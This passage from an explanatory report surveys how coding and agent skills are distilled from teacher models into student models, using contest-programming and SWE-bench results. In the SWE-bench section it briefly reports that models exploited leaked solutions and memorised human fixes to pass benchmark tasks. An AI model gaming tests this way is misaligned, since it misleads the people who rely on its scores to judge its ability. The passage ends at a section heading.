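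The details inside the steps mattered much less. A student trained only on traces with wrong final answers averaged 63.1%, and one trained on traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random averaged 62.0%. The appearance of reasoning did not help by itself. A student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used words like "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but it averaged only 53.5%. Models trained on ChatGPT's outputs had similarly copied its tone.

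These tests covered only mathematics, and the answer-only student may have scored lower partly because its format left an empty space where the reasoning belonged. The gap between 49.5% and 66.3% is still large, and all of it comes from the text that answer-only examples omit.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the six students. Their base models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The training set had about 800,000 examples, of which 211,129 were about code and averaged around 7,400 tokens. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It trained the students with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

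Codeforces, used in the table below, is a website that runs programming contests and rates contestants much as chess players are rated.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 16.9% | 954 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 57.5% | 1633 |
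| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 65.9% | 2029 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 32.9% | 759 |

Without a score for the untrained Qwen 32B, we can only give a range for how much of its gap to R1 distillation closed. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and that version scored 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The untrained model would presumably score no higher. Distillation closed 66% of the gap if the untrained model would score 40.2%, and 87% if it would score 0%.

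The Codeforces gap looks wider. Qwen 32B's rating is 338 points below the final R1's, and under the usual rating formula, a contestant that far behind another should finish ahead about one time in eight. But the comparison with the final R1 is slightly unfair, because DeepSeek collected the reasoning examples from an earlier checkpoint and then trained R1 further. The version of R1 from that stage scored 63.5% on LiveCodeBench and had a Codeforces rating of 1687, about the same as Qwen 32B's 1691.

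The same students became somewhat worse at factual questions after distillation. This contrast fits the Berkeley group's explanation that a trace can show a student how to use algorithms from its pretraining data but contains few of the facts the student lacks.

DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, so this was distillation rather than imitation in the strict sense, whether or not the allegations about R1's own training data are true. Outsiders could have done the same copying, since anyone could run R1 and save its reasoning traces.

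### More traces and harder problems

In experiments on mathematics and code, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, only 5,000 of which were about programming. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 48.9% to 57.9%, closing 88% of the gap to QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 59.1% on the same problems.

Training on a small set of traces helps less with harder problems. Li and colleagues also trained the student on the public Bespoke-Stratos set of 17,000 R1 traces, and it scored 57.0%. *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), another Nvidia study, tested the Bespoke-Stratos project's own 32-billion-weight model on 279 newer LiveCodeBench problems. The model solved 30.1% of them and 2.4% of the hard ones.

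Nvidia responded by scaling up the data. The team gathered 28,904 contest problems from ten websites and had R1 write 736,712 Python solutions with traces, about 25 per problem. To check for contamination, the team searched for training problems that resembled test problems and had two language models compare the closest pairs. The team then read the 90 suspicious cases and found no paraphrased test problems. The scores below are from fine-tuning alone, alongside those of DeepSeek's own students on the same test. CodeContests is a second set of contest problems.

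| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 86.6% | 43.8% | 7.0% | 38.0% | 11.1% |
| Nvidia's 7B student | 95.4% | 64.0% | 18.0% | 51.3% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek's 14B student | 98.5% | 62.9% | 17.1% | 51.3% | 17.6% |
| Nvidia's 14B student | 97.6% | 74.4% | 27.6% | 59.4% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 98.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% | 58.1% | 18.3% |
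| Nvidia's 32B student | 98.2% | 76.2% | 31.5% | 61.8% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 98.5% | 79.8% | 37.4% | 65.6% | 26.2% |

Even the 7-billion-weight student nearly matched R1 on easy problems. It solved about half as many hard problems as R1, while the largest student solved 84% as many. An overall score can therefore miss most of what a small student failed to copy.

The two 32B students started from the same base model and learned from nearly the same teacher, so the difference between them probably comes from the data. Nvidia trained its student only on programming traces, and used over three times as many of them. If 40.2% is again the highest plausible score for the untrained model, Nvidia's student closed at least 85% of the gap.

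Scores were still rising when the team ran out of training data. Adding new and difficult problems produced the largest gains. Discarding solutions that failed their tests did not help. The teacher model, R1, is also least reliable on hard problems, and it failed more than 60% of those in LiveCodeBench.

The students learned skills that carried over between programming languages. Ahmad and colleagues also trained the 32B model on 356,000 traces that ended in C++ programs. This version scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench in Python, against 61.7% for the version trained on twice as many Python traces. The gap would have been much larger if the students had only memorised how R1 writes Python programs.

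### What reinforcement learning adds

A distilled student can go on to practise without its teacher. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, called GRPO, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, a computer runs them against tests, and each attempt gets a reward r, say 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes its tokens up or down, is

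advantage = (r − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, training makes none of them more or less likely. Distillation therefore helps by increasing the number of problems on which at least one attempt succeeds.

In *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance fine-tuned a base model with 8 billion weights on a few thousand traces, largely from R1, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model scored 39.0% on LiveCodeBench after fine-tuning and 53.6% after 250 steps of reinforcement learning. On the most recent four months of problems, its score rose from 13.6% to 27.6% on hard problems and from 39.6% to 65.8% on medium ones.

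The team deliberately kept the distillation small. Training on more traces would have raised the initial score, but the researchers wanted to leave the model room to develop its own ways of solving problems. They also started from the base model instead of their instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned model scored higher right after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning it reverted to patterns from its earlier training and finished lower.

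It isn't clear that this restraint helped. Nvidia's 7B student reached 51.3% by fine-tuning alone, with perhaps a hundred times as many traces. The two teams used different base models and slightly different months of LiveCodeBench, but models that appear in both tests scored only 1.5 to 3 points lower in ByteDance's. A student of this size could apparently reach a similar level either by imitating many traces, which lets it skip much of the practice, or by imitating few and then practicing with test cases and more computing power.

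DeepSeek's 32B model reached only 40.2% through reinforcement learning, but Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, which combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, scored 61.3% in Nvidia's test and beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek's comparison therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is a poor choice for small models.

### Where a gold-medal score came from

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, Nvidia, September 2026) gives the clearest account of copying reasoning for contest programming. The researchers tested their models on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where secondary-school students solve six problems for up to 600 points, the finals of the ICPC, a university team contest, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which has olympiad-level problems. The teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Flash,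 an open-weight model.

The smaller of the two students, Nemotron-3-Nano, has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Nvidia fine-tuned it in three passes over 1.2 million of the teacher's traces for 22,000 problems, then applied reinforcement learning. All scores in the table are for single attempts.

| Nemotron-3-Nano | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
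| Before training | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After distillation | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Teacher | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| Share of the gap closed by distillation | 74% | 62% | 102% |
| Share closed after both | 80% | 70% | 104% |

Distillation produced nearly all of the improvement, but it helped least on the ICPC problems, where an attempt earns credit only if it passes every test. Reinforcement learning added 1 to 4 points. Without distillation first, reinforcement learning raised the IOI score only from 21.7% to 24.9% in 30 steps.

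ByteDance's much larger gain is consistent with this, because Seed-Coder had seen only a few thousand traces and so had more left to learn by practice. It also practised for 250 steps, while Nvidia selected the model it had after 39. Ficek and colleagues note that a single pass-or-fail reward is a weak signal for an attempt that may run to 255,000 tokens. A longer run might have improved Nvidia's model more.

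One attempt by the finished student earned 291 points at IOI 2025, short of the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. Using more computation when answering raised the total to 468. In each of five rounds, the system generated up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. This stayed within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

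The score rose by 338 points from 130. Distillation contributed 150 of those points, reinforcement learning 11, and extra computation 177, but that split depends on the order of the steps. The untrained model reached only 272 points even with 200 attempts and credit for its best result on every part of every problem, while the distilled student earned 280 in one attempt. Without distillation, the extra computation would have been spent choosing among much worse programs. Some of the traces also showed the teacher improving an earlier solution, which is the skill that the five rounds rely on.

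The student also did not overtake its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a single attempt, the teacher earned about 332 points and the student earned 291. The student's 468 points came from a procedure that might have raised the teacher's score as well, so the single-attempt scores are the fair comparison.

The larger student, Nemotron-3-Ultra, has 550 billion weights and was already close to the teacher. Nvidia fine-tuned it once on 477,642 traces and left out reinforcement learning, partly because of the cost. Its IOI score rose from 45.5% to 50.7% and its ICPC score from 54.0% to 57.4%. That would close 53% and 29% of its gaps with the teacher, but both percentages are rough because the earlier scores come from a different version of the model than the one Nvidia fine-tuned. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the model already beat the teacher by 72.6% to 69.5% before the fine-tuning, and it gained another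 two points.

For the 2026 olympiad, Nvidia replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's traces with those of a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which scored 66.0% on IOI 2025. The larger student's score rose from 50.7% to 59.4%. In the experiments with short functions, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 had made almost no difference, so the teacher's strength seems to matter more on harder problems.

The GLM-5.2 student also wrote slightly shorter answers, which leave time for more attempts in a timed contest. Students tend to reproduce the length of their teacher's answers, and *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that distillation can pass on a teacher's habit of reasoning for longer than a problem requires.

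Nvidia ran this version live during IOI 2026, before the problems became public, so it cannot have trained on them. It scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' time limits and without internet access. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 of Nvidia's GPUs, with up to 1,000 candidate programs per problem in the last round. The result shows how well a system built on a distilled model can perform, but not how much of GLM-5.2's ability the student copied, because GLM-5.2 did not compete with the same resources.

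### Teachers that hide their reasoning

R1, QwQ, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so Nvidia and the others could collect their full reasoning traces. Proprietary models usually reveal at most a summary. The experiment with deleted steps suggests that withholding the traces makes a model's abilities harder to copy, since a student trained only on solutions got none of the traces' benefit.

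Hiding the teacher's reasoning traces gives only partial protection. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) report in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that students still improved substantially at reasoning when the teacher revealed only answers and summaries. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that a more accurate student has not necessarily reconstructed the teacher's original reasoning. The student may have learned a different line of reasoning that leads to the same answers.

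An imitator may not need the hidden traces. It can learn the general habit of planning, testing and correcting from an open-weight teacher, as Nvidia's student models did, and then practise by reinforcement learning on problems that come with tests. A proprietary model could still help by writing new problems or by grading attempts, as GPT-5.2 did in the mathematics experiment of Hong and colleagues. Hiding traces therefore does little to keep rivals from building strong models for contest programming. It may protect the margin by which the best proprietary models exceed the best open-weight ones. These experiments don't show how much of that margin an imitator could copy, because they measured the share of the gap closed only against teachers with visible traces.

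## Copying agents that work on whole code repositories

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, and the solution fits in one file. A software project keeps its files, tests and change history in a repository, and users report faults in messages called issues. An issue, by contrast, often describes only a symptom, so whoever fixes it has to find the cause, perhaps among hundreds of files, and change the right lines without breaking anything else.

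A model can seldom complete a task in a whole code repository with a single answer, so developers run it as an agent. A program such as SWE-agent or OpenHands passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. The model uses that output to choose its next command. The full record of the session, including commands, edits and results, is called a trajectory. To copy an agent, an imitator collects the teacher's trajectories.

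### One repair, step by step

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trajectory in which a student model fixed a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Python objects normally store their data in a dictionary. A class can save memory by declaring a fixed list of "slots" instead, but the dictionary comes back if any class it inherits from omits the declaration. A user had noticed that SymPy's symbols had no dictionary in version 1.6.2 but had one in version 1.7, and suspected a parent class but did not know which.

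1. The agent read the issue and wrote a short script that created a symbol and printed its dictionary. This reproduced the fault.
2. It made a first edit and ran the script again. The dictionary was still there.
3. It tried to check every parent class with a one-line command, which failed because of a syntax error. It then put the same check in a file and ran that.
4. The output showed that a class called Printable declared no slots. The agent opened the file that defines Printable and added one line, an empty list of slots.
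5. It ran the first script again, and the dictionary was gone.

The agent succeeded because it could see that its first edit had failed. When the same team had its model follow a fixed procedure that required naming the faulty file before editing anything, the model chose the wrong file in all 40 attempts, usually the one that defines symbols.

### SWE-bench Verified and its flaws

The usual test of such agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python repositories. People checked that the descriptions were clear and the tests reliable. The agent gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the human fix. It solves the task if its changes make the same failing tests pass as the human fix did, without breaking any others. Most tasks are small. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average human fix changes 14 lines, usually in one file.

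*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best model solved 97.0% of the tasks and the third best 96.2%. The evaluation company Vals AI had by then archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it in February, after auditing 138 tasks that a strong model often failed and finding flaws in at least 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct repairs. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks.

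These findings make the top scores look odd. If about 82 tasks are flawed, a model that fails only 15 of the 500 must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Some flaws may be easy to get around, but when a test rejects correct repairs, a model that remembers the original repair has an easier time passing.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect by removing the tasks it judged contaminated. The scores of ten leading entries fell by up to 11.8% of their value. They fell by more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on shorter tasks. Other evidence is more ambiguous. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on this benchmark but at most 53% elsewhere. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) suggests that the benchmark's clearer issue descriptions might explain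 the difference. It also found many opportunities for contamination but fewer confirmed cases.

Most of the groups discussed below left the benchmark's 12 repositories out of their training tasks. Contamination is still possible, because the fixes may have been in the pretraining data of a student's base model, and training that model as an agent may help it use what it memorized.

### Making the training data

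Imitating a chatbot requires only questions to ask it, but imitating a coding agent also requires a working copy of a project, with its supporting libraries installed and its tests running. Past changes to real projects seldom yield usable tasks. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran tests before and after 102,582 such changes and kept only those that made a failing test pass and broke nothing, which left 2,308 tasks (2.2%).

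Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, worked in the opposite order. They took projects whose tests already passed and broke them. An agent installed 128 popular Python projects, and a person checked the installations. The team then inserted faults in several ways:

- A language model rewrote a function from its description, or put an error in on purpose.
- A simple program deleted a loop or swapped an operator.
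- A language model undid an improvement that the project's programmers had once made.
- The team combined several small faults into a larger one.

About half of these changes made at least one test fail, which gave 50,137 tasks. A language model then wrote issue reports in the style of real ones.

The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proprietary model from Anthropic, running in SWE-agent with a limit of 75 steps. It made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts passed the tests. The team kept only successful trajectories, at most three per task, for a final set of 5,016 that averaged 29 actions each.

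The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on very long texts. In the later *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) left the computer's output out of the loss, so that the student learned to write commands and not to predict that output. The notation for commands also matters. Claude's differed from the student's, and fine-tuning on Claude's trajectories without converting them did not work.

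### What the student learned from Claude

The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It solved 6.8% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 40.2% afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.2% in the same tool setup, so the student closed 65% of the gap. The *Kimi-Dev* paper reports 62.3% for Claude, which would lower the share to 60%.

An otherwise similar student reached 28.2% after training on only 500 trajectories from two older teachers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It achieved nearly two-thirds of the full improvement with a tenth of the data. A model that can already program apparently needs few examples to learn to search a repository, edit a file and run a test.

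Students also copy the teacher's working habits, including bad ones. Yang, Lieret and colleagues put a failing test into the issue reports of the training tasks, which gave the teacher less reason to write its own script to reproduce the fault. On the benchmark, where the issues contain no such test, a small student trained on these trajectories tried to reproduce the fault in 127 of 500 tasks, compared with 379 for a student trained on ordinary reports.

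The 32B student's most visible weakness was repetition. In more than a quarter of its runs, it used the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, typically opening one part of a file after another when a search would have been quicker. Claude did this in fewer than 4% of its runs. Runs with this much repetition failed 89% of the time, and 53% of the student's failures ended at a limit on steps or cost. One would expect this pattern if errors accumulate.

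However, repetition may be only a symptom. When the researchers added warnings and forced the student to choose other commands, it repeated itself much less but solved slightly fewer tasks (38.4%). When it finished without hitting a limit, 60% of its repairs were right, close to Claude's 63%, but the tasks it finished were probably mostly the easier ones.

Narrower imitation also worked well here. The researchers trained the finished student on 700 more trajectories from SymPy alone, using a version of the code older than the test issues. Its score on 22 SymPy issues rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with only a small loss elsewhere. Twenty-two issues are too few for a precise estimate, but a company that wants an agent for its own codebase might reasonably try this.

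### A better-prepared starting model

The *Kimi-Dev* team, led by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fine-tuned a different model on the same 5,016 trajectories, and it solved 48.6%. Before that, the team had trained the model, starting from Qwen2.5-72B, on about 150 billion tokens of GitHub code changes and synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents at work, then on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded repairs that passed the tests. In the last two stages, the model practised separate skills, such as finding the faulty file, editing it and writing a test, rather than whole repairs as an agent.

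The 8-point advantage over SWE-smith's student may partly reflect differences other than this preparation, because the Kimi-Dev model is more than twice as large and could take 100 steps instead of 75. For a fairer comparison, Yang, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the unprepared 72B model on the same trajectories. Over three runs of the benchmark, or 1,500 attempts per model, the unprepared model succeeded 578 times (39%) and the prepared one 718 times (48%), so preparation added about nine points. The unprepared 72B model did no better than SWE-smith's 32B coding model, so size alone did not help.

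The prepared model also needed only about 100 of Claude's trajectories to match what the unprepared model achieved with all 5,016. This fits the Berkeley group's explanation of chat imitation, since a model that already has the skills should need fewer examples.

### More trajectories

Zeng and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 8,209 successful trajectories from eight teachers. Two open-weight DeepSeek models supplied over a third of them, and the rest came from proprietary models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and ByteDance. The student's score rose steadily with more data, reaching 38.0% without levelling off. The researchers tested four of the teachers in the same tool setup. The student beat three of them and fell just short of the fourth, DeepSeek-V3-0324, which scored 38.8%. The four did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest success rate on the training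 tasks. The student could outscore some of its teachers because it trained only on successful runs.

The SWE-Next project trained students on about 3,700 trajectories from newer proprietary teachers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. A 7-billion-weight student rose from 1.8% to 17.4%, and a 14-billion-weight one from 4.0% to 30.0%. The older Claude 4 Sonnet scores 72.7% in the *Kimi-Dev* comparison. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet is at least that good, the larger student closed at most 38% of the gap between its original score and that teacher's. Liang and colleagues credit their gains to better tasks more than to better teachers, but their controlled comparison with an earlier dataset, using the same teacher for both, gave 8.2% against 7.8%, a difference of two tasks.

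Ludwig and colleagues, at Nvidia, used far more data and an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They first collected 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher could read and edit files but not run any code. They didn't have to install each project, so they could use 150,000 real changes. They then added about 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher ran code. The student, built on the same 32B model as SWE-smith's, solved 62.2%, compared with 69.6% for its teacher.

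Training on the 13,000 ordinary trajectories alone gave 55.7%, and adding the other 300,000 raised the score by 6.5 points. In a separate test with a 14B student, raising the number of changes from 4,000 to 150,000 lifted the score from 42.1% to 49.1%, with most of the gain coming early. Skywork's student used the same base model and tool setup and was trained on 8,209 trajectories, but it scored almost 18 points below the student trained on 13,000. The number of trajectories is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A stronger teacher for the latter probably does, though the training details also differed.

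*OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), also from Nvidia, released 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages. The teachers were two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. The best student, which started from Qwen3-Coder-30B, scored 61.7%, compared with 51.6% before this training.

The table compares the main results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Project and starting model | Teacher | Trajectories | Before → after | Teacher's score | Share of the gap closed |
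|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | 5,016 | 6.8% → 40.2% | 58.2% | 65% |
| Kimi-Dev, prepared Qwen2.5 72B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | 5,016 | – → 48.6% | 58.2% | – |
| Skywork-SWE, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Six proprietary, two open-weight | 8,209 | 6.4% → 38.0% | 20.0–38.8% (four teachers) | – |
| SWE-Next, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5-mini (proprietary) | 3,693 | 4.0% → 30.0% | – | – |
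| SWE-HERO, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B (open-weight) | 300,000 + 13,000 | 6.4% → 62.2% | 69.6% | 88% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, Qwen3-Coder 30B | Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 207,489 from both teachers | 51.6% → 61.7% | 72.0% | 50% |
| | MiniMax-M2.5 (open-weight) | | | 80.2% | 35% |

The SWE-HERO and Open-SWE-Traces students finished with almost the same score, but one closed 88% of its gap and the other at most 50%, mainly because they started from different scores. Qwen2.5-Coder could program well but had barely learned to work as an agent, so its starting score of 6.4% understates its programming ability. An experiment by Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues supports this reading. They gave the same training to a general Qwen3 model that began at 22.0% and to the coding model that began at 51.6%. In OpenHands, the two ended at 56.0% and 57.0%. So when a student in this field closes a large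 share of its gap, part of the gain comes from the easy first step of learning to use the tools.

The two highest scores come from open-weight teachers, but the Nvidia teams trained only on text, which proprietary agents also produce. Reasoning traces may matter less here than in contest programming. The best Open-SWE-Traces student scored higher when it acted without writing out its reasoning first (61.7% against 59.3%). This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of trajectory came from different teachers and the researchers suspect that the student needed more training to reason well. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but it has to reveal the agent's commands if they run on the customer's own computer.

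### Harder problems and longer work

SWE-bench Pro has longer, harder tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and its makers chose code that was less likely to be in training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that leading models solved roughly 23% of Pro at its release, when comparable models scored above 70% on Verified, but cautions that difficulty explains part of the gap. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an audit of Pro in which models exploited leaked solutions and scored substantially worse without them.

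Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues report results for the best student, its starting model and its teachers on Verified, on Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in languages other than Python. With Qwen3.5-122B as the teacher, the figures are:

| Benchmark | Before training | Student | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 50% |
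| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.5% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 28.4% | 36.8% | 53.6% | 33% |

The teacher's score on Pro was about three-quarters of its score on Verified, while the student's was 60% of its own. Measured against MiniMax-M2.5, the student closed 31% of the gap on Pro and 35% on Verified, so the decline is less clear with that teacher. With either teacher, about two-thirds of the gap remained on Pro, the harder benchmark.

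It is hard to judge performance on long tasks from these figures, because few of the test tasks would take a programmer more than a few hours. In Kimi-Dev, after training on the same trajectories, the unprepared model gained little from being allowed more than about 50 turns, while the fully prepared one was still solving additional tasks beyond 70. This hints that the ability to keep making progress came more from the preparation than from Claude's examples.

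### Other languages and other tools

SWE-smith's student learned only from Python projects, and almost none of its improvement carried over to other programming languages. It solved 8.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 6.5% before training and 43% for Claude, so training closed about 5% of the gap. In some trajectories, the student wrote Python-like code in files that were clearly in another language.

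Larger amounts of Python data transferred much better. The SWE-HERO student solved 44.1% of the same benchmark, and its teacher solved 54.7%. The 300,000 trajectories generated without running code helped more here than on Verified. Without them, the student scored only 30.8%. Training directly on other languages helps further. In the Open-SWE-Traces experiments, replacing the Python-only data with the full set raised the multilingual score from 43.1% to 57.1%, although the full set was also about four times as large.

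A student's score also depends on the program that runs its commands. Zeng and colleagues report that their student beat SWE-smith's by 6.8 points when both ran in OpenHands. That implies a score of about 31% for SWE-smith's student, nine points lower than in SWE-agent, where it was trained. When Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues trained students in one program and ran them in the other, the students lost between 0.7 and 4.6 points. Even the student trained in both programs scored 57.1% on the multilingual tasks in SWE-agent and 48.4% in OpenHands, where it got stuck in loops on 5% to 10% of tasks.

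A student may fail altogether when the test and the tools both change. Scale-SWE-Agent, another open model, was trained on about 71,000 Python trajectories and solved 59.2% of Verified when the Nvidia team tested it in OpenHands. The team ran SWE-bench Pro only in SWE-agent, where the model failed on most tasks and the team could not obtain a meaningful score. The failure may be due more to unfamiliar tools than to difficult code.

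### Newer issues

The fairest test would use issues that programmers reported after the student and its base model had finished training. The Kimi-Dev team came closest, using 300 issues from October 2024 to March 2025 in SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks. The prepared model had a clear lead after training on a few trajectories, but the gap was much smaller after training on all 5,016. The benefit of preparation was therefore less certain on these issues than on Verified.

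The two Nvidia studies of 2026 tested their students only on benchmarks from the SWE-bench family. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, a similar collection, are still growing and offer suitable newer tasks. But Open-SWE-Traces took its training tasks from SWE-rebench, so only issues added later could be used to test how well its students repair faults they have never seen.

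## Why programming differs from chat as a target for imitation

Imitating a stronger model has produced large gains in programming, whereas in general chat it has mostly changed the student's style. Several plausible reasons could explain the difference. Developers can test the teacher's programs and discard the ones that fail. Programming is a narrower target than conversation, so the same amount of data covers more of it. Base models learn a lot of programming in pretraining, so fine-tuning may only have to bring out that ability. Finally, a program has to work to score well, so part of the difference may come from how researchers measure success.

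The explanations with the strongest evidence are narrow data and a well-prepared base model, although both help with other tasks too. Removing incorrect programs from the training data matters much less than one might expect.

### One base model, many datasets

In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve public datasets and gave the resulting models the same tests. The HumanEval column below shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in ten attempts. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to text-davinci-003's.

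| Training data | Examples | MMLU | School mathematics | Big-Bench Hard | HumanEval, ten attempts | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 28.6 | – |
| Code Alpaca | 20,022 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Baize (ChatGPT dialogues) | 210,311 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
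| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| ChatGPT itself | – | 67.9 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 88.4 | 83.6 |

Alpaca and Code Alpaca make the fairest comparison, because text-davinci-003 generated both datasets using the Self-Instruct method. Code Alpaca raised the coding score by 5.6 points and left the other abilities unchanged or slightly worse. Alpaca had more than twice as many examples but raised the coding score by only 1.3 points.

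General data also improved coding. GPT4-Alpaca, which pairs Alpaca's general tasks with longer answers from GPT-4, did better on HumanEval than Code Alpaca. ShareGPT's conversations matched Code Alpaca's score but included eight times as many examples. The ShareGPT result seems at odds with the flat scores that the Berkeley group got from similar conversations, but the two groups ran the tests differently. No dataset brought LLaMA close to ChatGPT, and Code Alpaca closed about 9% of the coding gap.

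Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, made a similar comparison with reasoning traces. They collected 31,600 answers from DeepSeek-R1 for each of many sources of questions and trained the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model separately on each set. The model trained on the best set of programming questions averaged 27.5% on code benchmarks and 47.9% on mathematics, while the one trained on the best set of mathematics questions averaged 12.4% on code and 58.8% on mathematics. Using fewer sources also helped within programming. Questions from the two best sources gave a code average of 27.3%, compared with 20.8% for a mixture of sixteen sources.

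Targeted data also helped with factual questions in 2023, but a few thousand examples seem to help much more in programming.

### What the base model contributes

Wang, Ivison and colleagues also trained four base models of about 7 billion weights on the same mixture of human and GPT-written data. On the coding test, OPT scored 8.9%, Pythia 20.9%, LLaMA 29.1% and LLaMA 2 33.9%. The amount of pretraining rises in the same order, from 180 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Among LLaMA models of different sizes, training on the mixture added 2.5 to 8.6 points, but the largest model started 26 points ahead of the smallest.

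The four models ranked in the same order on MMLU, so a better base model helps with knowledge as well as with code. Code and knowledge may differ in what fine-tuning can add to a good base model. Programs combine a fairly small stock of parts, such as loops, running totals and lookups, which appear many thousands of times in pretraining data. A student model that knows these parts can learn from examples how to combine them. Facts don't combine this way, because a model can't work out who founded one company from the founders of a hundred others.

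Li, Cao and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They trained eight student models on the same 17,000 traces from R1, and seven improved noticeably. They also gave the untrained models up to 128 attempts at each problem in a mathematics benchmark and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After training, models solved about as many problems in one attempt as they had in roughly 2 to 16 attempts before. Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and gained little from the traces.

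That comparison covers only mathematics, but the three base models trained on Magicoder's GPT-3.5 examples also scored very differently on short programs. Li, Cao and colleagues found too that adjusting fewer than 5% of a model's parameters worked almost as well on LiveCodeBench as adjusting all of them (56.2% against 57.9%). They took this as a sign that the student was learning patterns of reasoning more than new knowledge.

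### When the teacher is too far ahead

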